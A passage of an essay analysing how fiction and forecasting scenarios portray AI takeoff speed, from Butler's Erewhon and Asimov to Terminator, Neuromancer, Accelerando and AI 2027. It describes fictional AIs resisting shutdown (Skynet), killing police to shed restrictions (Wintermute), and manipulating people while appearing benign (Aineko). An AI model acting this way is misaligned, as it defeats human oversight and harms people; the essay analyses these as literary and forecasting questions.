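The two dates mark when Skynet went online and when it became self-aware, so even that classification assumes that they also mark the beginning and end of a takeoff. Self-awareness is a matter of consciousness rather than intelligence. Skynet could have passed human level on the first day or an hour before it became self-aware, and it may never have become superintelligent.

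"Geometric rate" sounds more precise than it is. A quantity grows geometrically if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If K₀ is what Skynet knows at the start and T is the time its knowledge takes to double, then after a time t it knows K₀ × 2^(t/T). The film doesn't specify K₀ or T, or how anyone would measure knowledge. The doubling time makes an enormous difference:

| Time to double | Growth over 25 days |
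|---|---|
| One day | About 34 million times |
| One week | About 12 times |
| One year | About 5 percent |

All three are geometric, like the growth of a savings account. Geometric growth is smooth and, unlike Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings, has no special moment. To explain why Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. and not a week later, the film would need a further assumption, that self-awareness begins once knowledge passes some threshold.

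The phrase doesn't explain what causes the growth either. Dyson says his processor "thinks and learns like we do", and people can learn a great deal without redesigning their brains. The Terminator doesn't say that Skynet improves its own design, so this may not be recursive self-improvement.

Skynet's victory doesn't depend on very fast growth. Its operators notice the change soon enough to try to shut it down, but they have already given it control of the missiles, so a machine no more intelligent than they are could have started the same war.

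### Vinge's case for a takeoff in hours

Vinge thought a hard takeoff could happen outside fiction too. In his 2008 essay *Signs of the singularity*, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined a research group trying variations on its theory until one experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world in a few hours. He based this partly on the speed of malicious software, such as the Slammer worm, and partly on the rise of humans among the other animals.

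Slammer spread across the internet on January 25, 2003. The program was only 376 bytes, about as long as a short paragraph, and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. At first, the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. It reached at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, too fast for people to intervene. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it.

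This is good evidence that software can spread in minutes, but weak evidence of how fast it can become more intelligent, because every copy of Slammer was the same. Many copies of an AI could be more intelligent than one if they worked together well, but an AI is much harder to copy onto other people's computers. The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes or more and need specialized chips that most computers don't have, so they would not necessarily spread as fast as a worm.

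The comparison with humans is more interesting because it involves a new kind of intelligence. Vinge pointed out that early humans could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals. But the rise of humans was fast only by the standards of evolution. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and people have farmed for about 12,000. A superintelligence that repeated everything since the first farms a thousand times faster would take 12 years, which is a soft takeoff.

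Fitting those 12,000 years into about 100 hours would take a speed-up of about a million. Vinge's prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards would manage it if slow thinking was what held history back. But much of the time the limit was something else, because crops had to grow, populations had to expand, and people had to make tools before they could use them to make better ones.

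Experiments also take time, even in Williams's novel. Prime Intellect has been puzzling over the Correlation Effect since Lawrence switched it on. It has found six to ten possible explanations but can't tell which is right until Lawrence brings measurements that other people made over two months of the previous year. Its breakthrough then takes a minute.

Both of Vinge's analogies also begin with the finished product. Slammer was complete when its author released it, and in the comparison with early humans Vinge assumes "systems that are similarly advanced beyond us". The analogies are better evidence for what a superintelligence could do to the world than for how quickly a human-level machine could become one. To explain that step, Vinge relies on the experiment that suddenly works. This is possible, since a program with one fatal bug may do nothing useful until someone fixes it. If AI were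 like that, researchers couldn't tell from the last failure that they were about to succeed. But if they can build partly successful versions first, people would see machines approaching human level before any of them went far beyond it. A hard takeoff would then need some other cause, such as recursive self-improvement with a design cycle of minutes or hours.

### What speed does for a plot

A fast takeoff gives a writer one decisive event that characters can try to prevent. The heroes of *Terminator 2* plan to stop the war by stopping Dyson and destroying his work. This would make little sense if dozens of laboratories were approaching superintelligence in small steps, because another one would soon get there. But Dyson's team is working from a smashed chip left behind by an earlier Terminator, and he admits that it gave them ideas they would never have had. The heroes therefore have reason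 to think that nobody else will make the discovery if they destroy the chip and the research.

Speed also keeps the cast small. During Prime Intellect's one-afternoon transition, a programmer, two military representatives and two company executives make the important human decisions. Nobody has time to consult a legislature or a foreign government, so readers are unlikely to wonder why they are absent. A writer who allowed ten years for the same events would have to explain what voters, courts and rival companies did in the meantime. Vinge (2005), in *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, remarked that a transition of days or hours "sounds tailor made for nightmares". Such stories are frightening in large part because they include nobody who could organize a response.

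Secrecy can have a similar effect, because institutions can't respond to a machine they don't know exists, however long it takes to grow. In Max Harms's novel *Red Heart*, a CIA spy takes a job at a hidden Chinese laboratory and finds Yunna, the world's first artificial general intelligence, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books. A review on the Bayesian Investor website describes the setting as an alternate 2025 only slightly different from the real one, with almost the same public AI systems. The laboratory's secrecy lets Harms keep most institutions out of the plot without setting it in the distant future.

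A takeoff that lasts hours leaves human characters very little to do once it starts. Williams gets around this by slowing the machine down, giving it a patient to keep alive and too little silicon. Bear keeps the cells inside one man long enough for his friend to investigate. *Terminator 2* does not show the growth. The Terminator summarizes Skynet's 25 days in about ten seconds of dialogue, which may be why the takeoff seems much faster than it is.

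## Stories in which the change takes years or ages

A slow takeoff gives human characters time to notice what is happening, argue about it and try to stop it. Samuel Butler imagined a very slow one about a century before I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion.

### Butler's mechanical kingdom

In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter of June 1863 to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Butler argued that people were building the machines that would succeed them as rulers of the earth. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its theory to machines, replacing natural selection with usefulness to people as what determines which ones survive. In his example, watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and clocks will become extinct if everyone comes to prefer watches.

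Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits a country that destroyed most of its machinery long ago. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded people to do this. The treatise compares machines to living things, so it has to address the obvious problems that machines don't struggle for survival or breed.

In the chapter called "The Machines", he argues that people do the machines' struggling for them. A mill owner who keeps old looms will lose business to a rival with better ones, so anyone who stops improving machinery is "left behind in the race of competition". The machines don't need to want anything for this to work. People also help them reproduce. Red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, but nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and people could likewise be part of the machines' reproductive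 system. Steam engines don't build other steam engines, but other machines make each of their parts.

The treatise's author fears the speed of this process more than he fears any existing machine. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and points to what machines have achieved in the last thousand. He argues that chance shaped the human body over millions of years, while people have put enormous labor into improving machines on purpose. An engineer can correct a fault in the next model, but a species has to wait for a lucky variation to appear and then spread over generations. Vinge later drew the same contrast between human thought and natural selection.

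This is a good reason to expect machines to improve faster than bodies, but it doesn't show how much they will improve. A long plateau could follow a thousand years of rapid progress. The treatise responds to the objection that the steam engine has already reached its basic form by noting that animals have kept hearts and lungs while changing in almost every other way. That makes further progress possible, though not certain.

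Even Butler's fast process is extremely slow by the standards of later fiction. Some Erewhonians would accept the rule of machines, and think it will come "hardly in ten thousand years, or ten times that". The treatise's author despises their attitude but uses similar figures, asking readers to imagine another twenty thousand or hundred thousand years of improvement. The two sides largely agree on the date but disagree about whether to act. Ten thousand years is about thirty times the longest date gap among the ten better-known works compared earlier.

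Butler expected machines to develop a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect had done for people, but it isn't clear that they would be superintelligent. People design the machines throughout, so the machines can improve only as fast as people improve them, unlike in Good's intelligence explosion.

Those who would accept machine rule expect to live like well-kept horses and dogs, treated kindly because the machines would need them as builders, stokers and repairers. Butler makes the same argument in his letter, where he writes that machine reproduction will "remain always in our hands". A few sentences later, however, he writes that machines may eventually acquire reproductive organs of their own, since people have an interest in developing them. This is a serious problem for the argument, because machines that could reproduce themselves would lose their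 reason to be kind.

The treatise doesn't raise this problem. Its writer just can't bear the thought that anything could surpass his race, or that his remote ancestors were anything other than human, which is odd after many pages of evolutionary argument. Butler was clearly joking in places, but in a preface to the second edition he denied that he had meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd. He also included a reply from another Erewhonian writer, who argues that machines are only extra limbs and that man is a "machinate mammal", so better machines mean better people. Butler later explained that this part came from a second article he had written for *The Press*. Since he argued both sides, the treatise is better read as a thought experiment than as a forecast.

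The Erewhonians act on it anyway. The author calculates that people would die out within six weeks if they lost every machine and all knowledge of how to make more, so he asks them to destroy only the machinery improvements from the last three hundred years. They settle on 271 years after a long quarrel over whether to spare a type of mangle used by washerwomen. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

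### "The Last Question"

Asimov's "The Last Question" follows a line of computers for ten trillion years. At each stage someone asks whether it is possible to reverse entropy, the gradual running down of the universe, and the computer replies that it doesn't have enough data. People have less to do with the computer each time:

| Time | Computer | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 2061 | Multivac, miles long and buried underground | Technicians feed it data, adjust questions for it and translate its answers |
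| A thousand years later or more | Microvac, a rod the length of a spaceship | A family rides in the ship it steers, and the father barely knows what it is |
| About 20,000 years after 2061 | Galactic AC | People who no longer age write reports for a Galactic Council and consult the computer through a two-inch cube |
| After the sun has died | Universal AC | Minds wander among the galaxies while their bodies lie in suspension, and nobody helps to build the computer |
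| When almost every star is a white dwarf | Cosmic AC | A single merged mind called Man asks the question and waits |
| After ten trillion years | AC | Nobody is left, because the last human mind has fused with the computer |

People never lose a fight with the computer, and it never takes anything they want to keep. The technicians of 2061 already tend it only "lightly and superficially", because it corrects itself faster than any person could. From then on, each generation gets more from the computer and understands it less than the one before. This is very close to the future the complacent Erewhonians predicted, in which people lose their position too gradually to feel insulted.

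By the time of the Universal AC, each computer designs and builds the next, which is a very slow form of recursive self-improvement. Each model exists for a million years or more before it is ready to build a better one. If each were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, as in Chalmers's example, a hundredfold gain would take at least 49 million years. Asimov explains that each computer needs this time to collect the data for designing its successor, and thinking faster wouldn't speed up the collection much. AC makes its final advance by thinking alone, but only at the end, when there is no data left to collect.

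The human population grows much faster. The Galactic AC has abolished death from old age, so the population doubles every ten years, and one character worries that people will fill a million galaxies in a thousand years. At that rate, they would actually fill a million in about two hundred years and all hundred billion in less than four hundred. Even a period that is short for the computer is therefore long enough for its users to run out of room, and their only response is to ask it for advice.

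In Asimov's "The Last Question", the last computer is still working on a problem that technicians gave the first one in 2061 over a five-dollar bet. It finally learns how to reverse entropy, but no one is left to hear the answer, so it starts a new universe. In that sense people influence the computer for ten trillion years, long after they can no longer supervise it. Asimov doesn't explain why the question survives so many redesigns, or how people's fusion with the computer is "somehow not a loss but a gain".

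### *Accelerando*

Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, one of Vinge's examples of a soft takeoff, fits the change into less than a century. Stross (2005) divided the novel into three parts, called "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". Each has three chapters, and roughly a decade passes between chapters. Kirkus Reviews places the opening in the second decade of this century, so the ninth chapter should fall in the 2090s or a little later.

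The early chapters follow Manfred Macx, an entrepreneur who relies on wearable computers for much of his memory and attention but whose life is still recognizably human, with an ex-wife and a tax problem. By the middle of the book, his daughter Amber controls automated factories that have turned parts of Jupiter's moons into computers, and a digital copy of her has left the solar system on a tiny starship.

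A bulletin in the fifth chapter announces "the moment of maximum change". About ten billion humans are alive, each surrounded by a cloud of software that does part of their thinking. Machines have taken Mercury apart and turned it into solar-powered computers, and Venus is next. Eight in ten people have joined the change. There have been a million outbreaks of "gray goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control, but a planetary immune system descended from the World Health Organization has so far contained them all. Stories of hard takeoff leave out this sort of institution.

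The next bulletin is set after the peak. Shells of rice-grain-sized computers now surround the sun. They contain about a thousandth of the mass of the solar system's planets, and could already run a billion civilizations as complex as the one that existed before the planets were dismantled. Some of the minds inside are at least a trillion times as complex as humanity. About two billion mostly unmodified people remain on Earth. They hide behind walls and wonder why everything has gone quiet, which the narrator describes as "mistaking acceleration for collapse".

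The takeoff lasts decades largely because planets are heavy. Small rocky ones are dismantled first, and the gas giants will take many times longer. Thought isn't limited in this way, and by the time the starship returns, the fastest thinkers at home will have lived through as much subjective time as the universe has left before stars stop forming, which Stross puts at many billions of years. If that is ten billion years and the ship is away for twenty, each calendar year contains 500 million years of thought. Even a takeoff that is soft in calendar time can therefore be impossible for an ordinary person to follow.

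Ordinary people can't earn a living either. The minds around the sun trade in what the novel calls Economy 2.0, which is too fast and strange for humans to take part in. To join, people would have to alter their minds so drastically that little of them would remain. Those who refuse call the new minds the Vile Offspring and retreat to the outer solar system, and later leave it altogether. The final chapter, "Survivor", opens in New Japan, a diamond cylinder fifty kilometers long where humans live now that the solar system is off limits. It is a hundred trillion kilometers (a little over ten light years) from the wreckage of Earth.

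*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the novel to people who expect AI to develop gradually, with many competing powers and defenses good enough to sustain something like a normal economy. Its author thinks these people usually picture only the early, comprehensible years, and values *Accelerando* for continuing well past them. The post calls the novel about as optimistic as a world of this kind could plausibly be, but doubts that humans would survive as well as they seem to, since they are safe around their dim stars only if not one of the new minds ever expands to take the matter they live on.

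A commenter on the post recalled the novel's explanation for why none does. Minds in Economy 2.0 have to stay near the center, where communication is fastest. By the time a probe reached another star, the economy would have changed a billion times and the prize would be worthless to its sender. The commenter didn't believe this, because even very short-sighted investors could buy a claim on a distant star and sell it a moment later to someone equally short-sighted. The objection seems right. People buy long-dated bonds they plan to sell next week, and minds that trade as well as the Vile Offspring could presumably do the same.

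Stross replied that the post had missed a key point: the narrator is Aineko, the Macx family's robot cat. Aineko is a superintelligent AI that looks like a pet because people are easier to manipulate that way, and it is not benevolent. Most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and the remaining refugees are struggling with a flood of artificial copies of historical figures. The "survivors" of the final chapter "aren't even themselves" but simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons. In a Hacker News comment in May 2026, Stross wrote more bluntly that "by the end of the book our entire species is extinct".

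The post's author admitted to having missed or forgotten Aineko's role. That is easy to do, because the final chapter describes New Japan as a place where "human beings hang out", and the description would read the same if Aineko had made it all up. The novelist's later comments don't have to settle what the novel means, but they make good sense of it. If Aineko is telling the story, readers have most reason to distrust the reassuring parts.

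The survivors could be simulations and still count as survivors, since the novel treats Amber's digital copy, one of its main characters, as a person. Stross's version is so bleak because the simulations aren't the people they think they are, and they exist only while they are useful to Aineko. The takeoff lasts equally long on either reading. A story can therefore have a slow takeoff and an ending that seems tolerable even though almost everyone in it dies.

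### *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*

Growth is slow in Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) because its digital creatures, called "digients", learn much as children do. A company called Blue Gamma sells the digients, which live in a virtual world. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains them before they go on sale. Many customers lose interest once their digients become demanding, and the company closes. Ana keeps one named Jax and spends years bringing him up.

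Chiang's digients start with the ability to learn but almost no knowledge. Ana concludes that the common sense a person gains from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to teach, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible". Progress depends on the teachers' patience, and a faster processor wouldn't give Ana more time to teach. By the end, the most advanced digients resemble adolescents who want to make their own decisions, and their owners aren't sure whether to let them.

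Superintelligence never arrives in Ted Chiang's "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", though one company hopes to develop it. When the virtual world of the digients, software beings raised by human owners, becomes obsolete, the owners approach the company for money to move them to a newer one. The company isn't interested because it wants a product, not minds that it would have to raise for decades and then treat as employees. Chiang seems to suggest that the qualities that would make such a mind valuable would also give it a claim to be more than property.

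Copying weakens this as an argument against fast growth. Ana needs many years to raise Jax, but anyone with his files could make a thousand more of him in an afternoon. Chiang knows this, since another company in the novella offers to pay for the move in return for copies of digients that it can retrain as sexual partners. Slow upbringing limits how soon the first capable mind appears, but not how many there are a week later. If somebody raised a digient to be a brilliant AI researcher, a million copies could start work together, and the next stage of growth might be very quick. This doesn't happen in the novella because Jax and his friends aren't brilliant.

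The owners can suspend their digients, copy them or return them to an earlier state, which is far more power than anyone has over Asimov's computers or the Vile Offspring. They have much less power over the market, which repeatedly forces them into choices they dislike.

### Whether time gives people control

Vinge's hopes for a soft takeoff rested partly on intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make human minds more capable. He favored this approach in his September 2005 talk. He admitted that it might not slow anything down, but thought it could help researchers keep up with events and retain some control over them. He also reported a friend's objection that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", so machines designed from scratch might be safer than amplified people.

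Amplification is the modern version of Butler's machinate mammal, and *Accelerando* shows another way it could go wrong. Most people in the novel do what Vinge recommended and keep up for a few decades, but only by changing so much that their successors have little in common with the people left outside. This is one novelist's guess and doesn't prove that amplification would fail, but it does show that keeping up with the machines and keeping humans in charge are different goals, and that achieving one may mean giving up the other.

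Only the Erewhonians use their extra time to halt the change, by giving up their machines. It helps that they act before the machines become dangerous, and that their country is hidden behind mountains, with no industrial rivals nearby. The decision still leads to a civil war. "The Book of the Machines" also warns that stopping gets harder the longer they wait, because the population has grown to depend on steam, and losing it suddenly would be like doubling the number of people without adding any food. Their isolation doesn't last either, which leaves them exposed to countries that have kept their machines. At the end of the novel, the narrator is back in England, trying to raise money for a gunboat to take to Erewhon.

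Slowness alone gives people little control in these stories, because each new machine is worth having and anyone who refuses it loses out to someone who doesn't. A hundred years of such choices can lead to the same outcome as a change that takes an afternoon. Asimov's characters have trillions of years and never seriously consider doing without the computer.

How long the machines need people seems to matter more than how long the takeoff lasts. Ana has power over Jax because he needs her teaching and somebody has to pay for his server. People lose their part in building Asimov's computers once the computers design their own successors, and the humans in *Accelerando* lose their bargaining power when the economy no longer has any use for them. Butler's complacent Erewhonians understood this better than their opponent did. They saw no cause for worry as long as people remained "in any way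 profitable to the machines", but they assumed people always would. Slow growth gives people a chance to set terms while the machines still depend on them. If they wait until that dependence ends, having more time no longer helps them.

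## How writers keep superintelligence out of view

Many novels about the far future contain no superintelligence, or mention one only in passing. Vernor Vinge thought such novels needed to explain why. In a January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He thought this made it impossible to write a realistic interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed "a nuclear war in between" to keep the world intelligible. By 1993 he was describing "an opaque wall across the future", so close that even an empire confined to the solar system probably lay behind it.

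In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that Mark Twain, brought forward to the 21st century, would understand it within a day or two, but that nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. After superintelligence, people would be in the goldfish's position, unable to understand the world rather than just surprised by it.

That alone wouldn't make human stories impossible, since people could still live their lives in a world they don't understand. Vinge's problem also requires superintelligence to matter so much that a story without it would be unrealistic. He made this explicit in a 2012 talk, saying that much of a future world would be incomprehensible if its most important actors were superhuman.

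In a 2003 note to his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. He suggested sorting space adventures by how they do it.

### Bans and police

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) keeps superintelligence out of the story with a ban on thinking machines. Thousands of years before the story begins, a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad destroyed them all. Its chief commandment survives in scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* traces the crusade's name to Samuel Butler, whose Erewhonians also destroyed their machines. In Herbert's empire, people do the work of computers. Trained advisers called Mentats make the calculations, and navigators take a drug called spice to foresee a safe course between the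 stars. Spice comes from only one planet, so the ban helps explain why the characters are fighting over that planet.

Vinge argued in 1993 that bans like this would fail, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that forbidding it just ensures that someone else gets it first. Herbert partly answers this by giving the navigators' guild a strong interest in the ban, since the guild would lose its monopoly if computers could do the navigators' job. But thousands of years of near-total obedience are still hard to believe. Any planet that cheated successfully would gain a great deal, and the novel's glossary mentions two planets, Ix and Richese, that escaped the worst of the jihad and still excel at machinery.

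The ban also applies only to machines, and Herbert still puts something like a superhuman person at the center of the story. The novel's hero, Paul Atreides, is the product of a long breeding program and comes to see many possible futures at once.

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), AIs work for companies and can hold limited citizenship. But one character explains that an agency called Turing will wipe any AI as soon as it starts working out how to make itself smarter. Because the rule targets recursive self-improvement and permits useful machines, Gibson can have AIs as major characters without having to imagine a superintelligence.

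In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, police prevent superintelligence from emerging until near the end of the book, and after that Gibson relies on its having other interests to keep it out of view. An AI called Wintermute recruits a hacker named Case and several others to remove the restrictions that stop it from merging with a second AI, and it kills the Turing agents who arrest Case. The merger succeeds shortly before the novel ends. The new mind tells Case that it is now the whole of the computer network, that nothing is different for people, and that it has found another of its kind in the Alpha Centauri system. In the sequels, the mind has broken into pieces, some of which deal with people as voodoo gods.

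### Different physics in different places

Laws can be broken, but in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) the obstacle is physics, which varies across the galaxy. In the Unthinking Depths, near the center, even human-level intelligence is impossible. Earth is in the next region out, the Slow Zone, where human minds work but nothing travels faster than light. Ships can do so in the Beyond, and past that is the Transcend, where minds can become godlike. (SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* allows superhuman AI in the Beyond as well, but Vinge told Lightspeed that it was impossible there.)

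Vinge did not claim to believe in the Zones. He called them a "magical assumption" in the same interview, and in 2003 he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that they were a "gimmick" and "a very tunable restriction on progress". Besides excluding superintelligence, the Zones let slow spaceships, fast spaceships and godlike machines exist side by side, so characters can travel from one to another. A writer would normally have to spread these over centuries of technological development.

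Vinge told Prometheus (1999), a libertarian science fiction newsletter, that a superintelligence that entered the Slow Zone would die, suspend operations or become dumber. At the end of the novel, the heroes can't outthink the Blight, the hostile power from the Transcend, but they release a countermeasure that pushes the edge of the Slow Zone outward over it. The expansion also strands or destroys many innocent civilizations. It is still one of the few plausible ways for people to beat a superintelligence in fiction, because it takes away the superintelligence's advantage before anyone has to compete with it.

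### Missing the event

Vinge had already tried another approach in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), which mostly takes place 50 million years from now. Its characters have "bobbles", sealed spheres inside which time stops, so anyone inside skips forward to the date it opens. Some people were in bobbles in the 23rd century when everyone else vanished, and they come out to an empty Earth. They have many theories about what happened, including an alien attack and the Second Coming. One man, whose bobble closed later than most, suspects that humanity turned into something greater, but he can't prove it.

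Vinge gives the survivors a smaller mystery they can solve. Someone has sabotaged a group jump into the future so that Marta Korolev, one of the leaders, is left behind, and she lives alone for decades before she dies. A detective among the survivors has to find out who did it. The murderer is a person with human motives, so the plot works even though nobody explains the greatest event in history. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* points out that the bobbles divide the world in time and the Zones divide it in space.

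Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) puts the emergence of superintelligence in its characters' past. According to a review in Strange Horizons, an artificial superintelligence called the Eschaton emerged in the late 21st century, so quickly that people didn't notice. It moved most of Earth's population to planets around other stars and gave them one important rule, not to change its past. Under relativity, a ship that travels faster than light could in principle arrive before it left. Someone could use such a ship to prevent the Eschaton from ever existing, so it punishes anyone who tries.

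In Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), an online discussion, Stross called the Eschaton, his novel's superintelligence, "a tap-dance around the yawning abyss" of Vinge's singularity, and said it also lets him have faster-than-light travel without paradoxes. The Eschaton's ban on time travel gives it a selfish reason to interfere in one kind of human activity and ignore nearly everything else. When an empire sends a war fleet on a course meant to arrive before the trouble starts, the Eschaton has a human engineer sabotage the ships' timing. The novel follows the engineer, who is much easier to write about than a superintelligence.

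### Why absence is weak evidence of what an author expected

Judging by *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the prequel to *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge expected no superintelligence for thousands of years. The novel is set about 8,000 years from now, when humans trade between the stars but no computer of theirs has ever become more intelligent than a human. The characters regard AI as one of history's "failed dreams".

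Vinge's forecasts at the time were completely different. Prometheus (1987), reviewing *Marooned in Realtime*, reported that the novel's afterword predicted a singularity that people then alive might live through, although the plot required a much later date. Vinge made his forecast of 2005 to 2030 a year after publishing *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and in 2003 he wrote that he still considered this range reasonable. In October 2009, while working on another Zones novel, he told McCauley (2009) in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". A few questions later, he said that the world was "on track" for his forecast.

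*A Deepness in the Sky* also leaves out the World Wide Web. Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999) explains that the far-future civilizations of *A Fire Upon the Deep* communicate through something like Usenet, a text-based discussion system from the 1980s. *Deepness* is a prequel, so a better network in it would have looked like a mistake, and Vinge avoided anything resembling the internet. The web was already widely used while he was writing, so the omission doesn't suggest that he doubted it.

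The absence of superintelligence from a novel is weak evidence that the writer doesn't expect it, because writers who do expect it also want human heroes and so have the same reason to leave it out. Suppose that in novels set in the year 10,000, all the doubters and nine in ten of the believers omit it. Its absence would then lower the odds that a particular writer is a believer by only a tenth. An elaborate explanation for the absence might even be evidence of belief, since a writer who had never taken superintelligence seriously would feel no need to give one.

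Vinge's novels contain some evidence about his views. He told Salon that *A Deepness in the Sky* shows what the universe would be like "if the technological optimists are not right", and he regarded the difficulty of writing very large programs as the main obstacle to intelligent machines. In 2007 he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he later described as the background to the novel. He thought that anyone with a firm idea of the future should also work out a plausible scenario in which it doesn't happen. The novel therefore reflects a real doubt, but readers need his forecasts to know how large that doubt was, and most novelists never publish forecasts.

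### Showing a superhuman mind from the outside

Vinge's problem would be much less serious if writers could portray superhuman minds convincingly. He ran into this difficulty early in his career, when he proposed a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), his story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is boosted by a link to a computer. In the sequel, the same thing would happen to a human. The magazine editor John W. Campbell turned it down. According to the web page *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, Campbell replied that Vinge couldn't write that story and neither could anyone else.

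Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls the idea that writers can't depict a superhuman mind silly. The editor John W. Campbell had published stories about space travel long before anyone went to space. We may not be able to imagine being a dog, the article argues, but we can study a dog's senses and work out what it perceives. Writers could likewise describe a superhuman by what it perceives and what it does as a result.

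Neither comparison quite works. A writer doesn't have to build a rocket to describe one, but must come up with a clever plan to show a character thinking of it. When people study dogs, the more intelligent animal describes the less intelligent one, whereas Campbell was asking for the reverse. The article's examples are also modest. The genetically altered people in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* need less sleep, and Charlie Gordon in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* reaches the upper limit of existing human abilities. But according to the article, Arthur C. Clarke's more advanced superhumans are almost impossible to imagine.

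A writer can fake a modest advantage in intelligence by spending a month on a deduction that a character makes in a second, and by arranging the clues so that it turns out to be right. This is enough to depict a mind that is only faster than a human's, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity. It is much less useful for depicting a qualitatively better mind, because extra time doesn't help an author who can't have the thought at all. A. E. van Vogt tried to show superior reasoning directly in *The World of Null-A*, and the SF Encyclopedia describes his hero's leaps of logic as often incomprehensible and apparently "rather silly".

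A more convincing approach is to tell the story through a witness who can't understand the superintelligence. In J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), a journalist tells the story of a brilliant child he can't follow. Ted Chiang says in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents* that the book is generally considered the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence. Chiang's very short story "The Evolution of Human Science" is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. Genetically altered "metahumans" have moved so far ahead that human scientists now spend their time trying to interpret metahuman discoveries. Parents can give a child this advantage, but the child will "grow incomprehensible to them" (quoted in SuperSummary). The story is better because Chiang never has to invent a metahuman discovery.

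Writers can portray a superintelligence through the people who witness it, because a witness can recognize superior ability without sharing it, just as a poor chess player can see who won. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the scientists' astonishment at the computer's printout conveys its intelligence better than any equation on the screen could. The human characters in *Accelerando* play the same role on a larger scale. The technique works even for a mind that exists very briefly, such as the "Twenty-One Second God" in a Lightspeed magazine story, which people know only from rumors that something woke up and went away again.

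Vinge combined the two methods. *A Fire Upon the Deep* opens with the Blight waking up, and the narrator immediately balks at describing it: "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." SuperSummary interprets this as a way to establish the novel's immense scale. The narrator then describes what happens anyway, mostly through the researchers' growing alarm and their attempt to escape.

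Indirect portrayal can therefore show that a mind is superhuman and how it affects people, which is enough for a good story. It is much worse at showing why the mind acts as it does. A witness who can't follow the mind's reasoning can't tell whether its motives make sense, so the writer can give it almost any motive the plot requires. For example, Gibson's merged AI is more interested in Alpha Centauri than in running the world, and readers can only accept what it tells them.

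## Scenarios that forecasters write as stories

Scenario fiction consists of stories about AI that show what their writers think could happen. These writers have less freedom than novelists to leave a superintelligence's methods and motives vague. They commit to dates, state many of their assumptions and make predictions that other people can check. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025 as both a story and a forecast.

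Scenario writers also tend to work forwards from the present, unlike novelists. In *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario from August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo observed that most authors write stories backwards, choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it. *Terminator 2* works this way, with the plot determining the date of the war. Kokotajlo instead wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. According to *AI 2027*, his scenario correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports, more than a year before ChatGPT.

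In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin lists the need to entertain among the problems with fiction about AI. Forecasters who write their scenarios forwards still face this problem. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, and his co-authors credit him with the fun parts. But the team also published its forecasts separately, so readers can judge the numbers without the story.

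### The AI Impacts vignettes

The *AI Vignettes Project* was an early attempt to make such stories realistic. It was run by AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, and had held two small writing workshops by October 2021. Participants wrote a short story about the future of AI, asked for comments on its realism, and revised it until they received little further criticism.

This process probably removes obvious mistakes, such as a company training a huge model without anyone supplying the electricity, but it is a weaker test of whether the story is likely. Commenters may stop objecting because they share the author's assumptions or are tired of rereading the same draft. AI Impacts also had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased set of scenarios, so counting the vignettes that end badly would give little evidence of how likely a bad ending is.

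The vignettes are part of a larger collection, AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, which also includes mainstream novels and films. AI Impacts generally includes a work if enough of it is plausible or "correctly evocative". It tags entries by features such as fast takeoff, government projects and brain emulations, and rates how strongly it recommends each one to people thinking about the future of AI. It calls the ratings very rough and probably inconsistent. A story can score well because it is easy to read or gives a useful intuition, so a high rating doesn't mean AI Impacts expects the events to happen.

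### How *AI 2027* reaches superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows an American company called OpenBrain and the series of AIs it builds to speed up its own research. It measures the speedup with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

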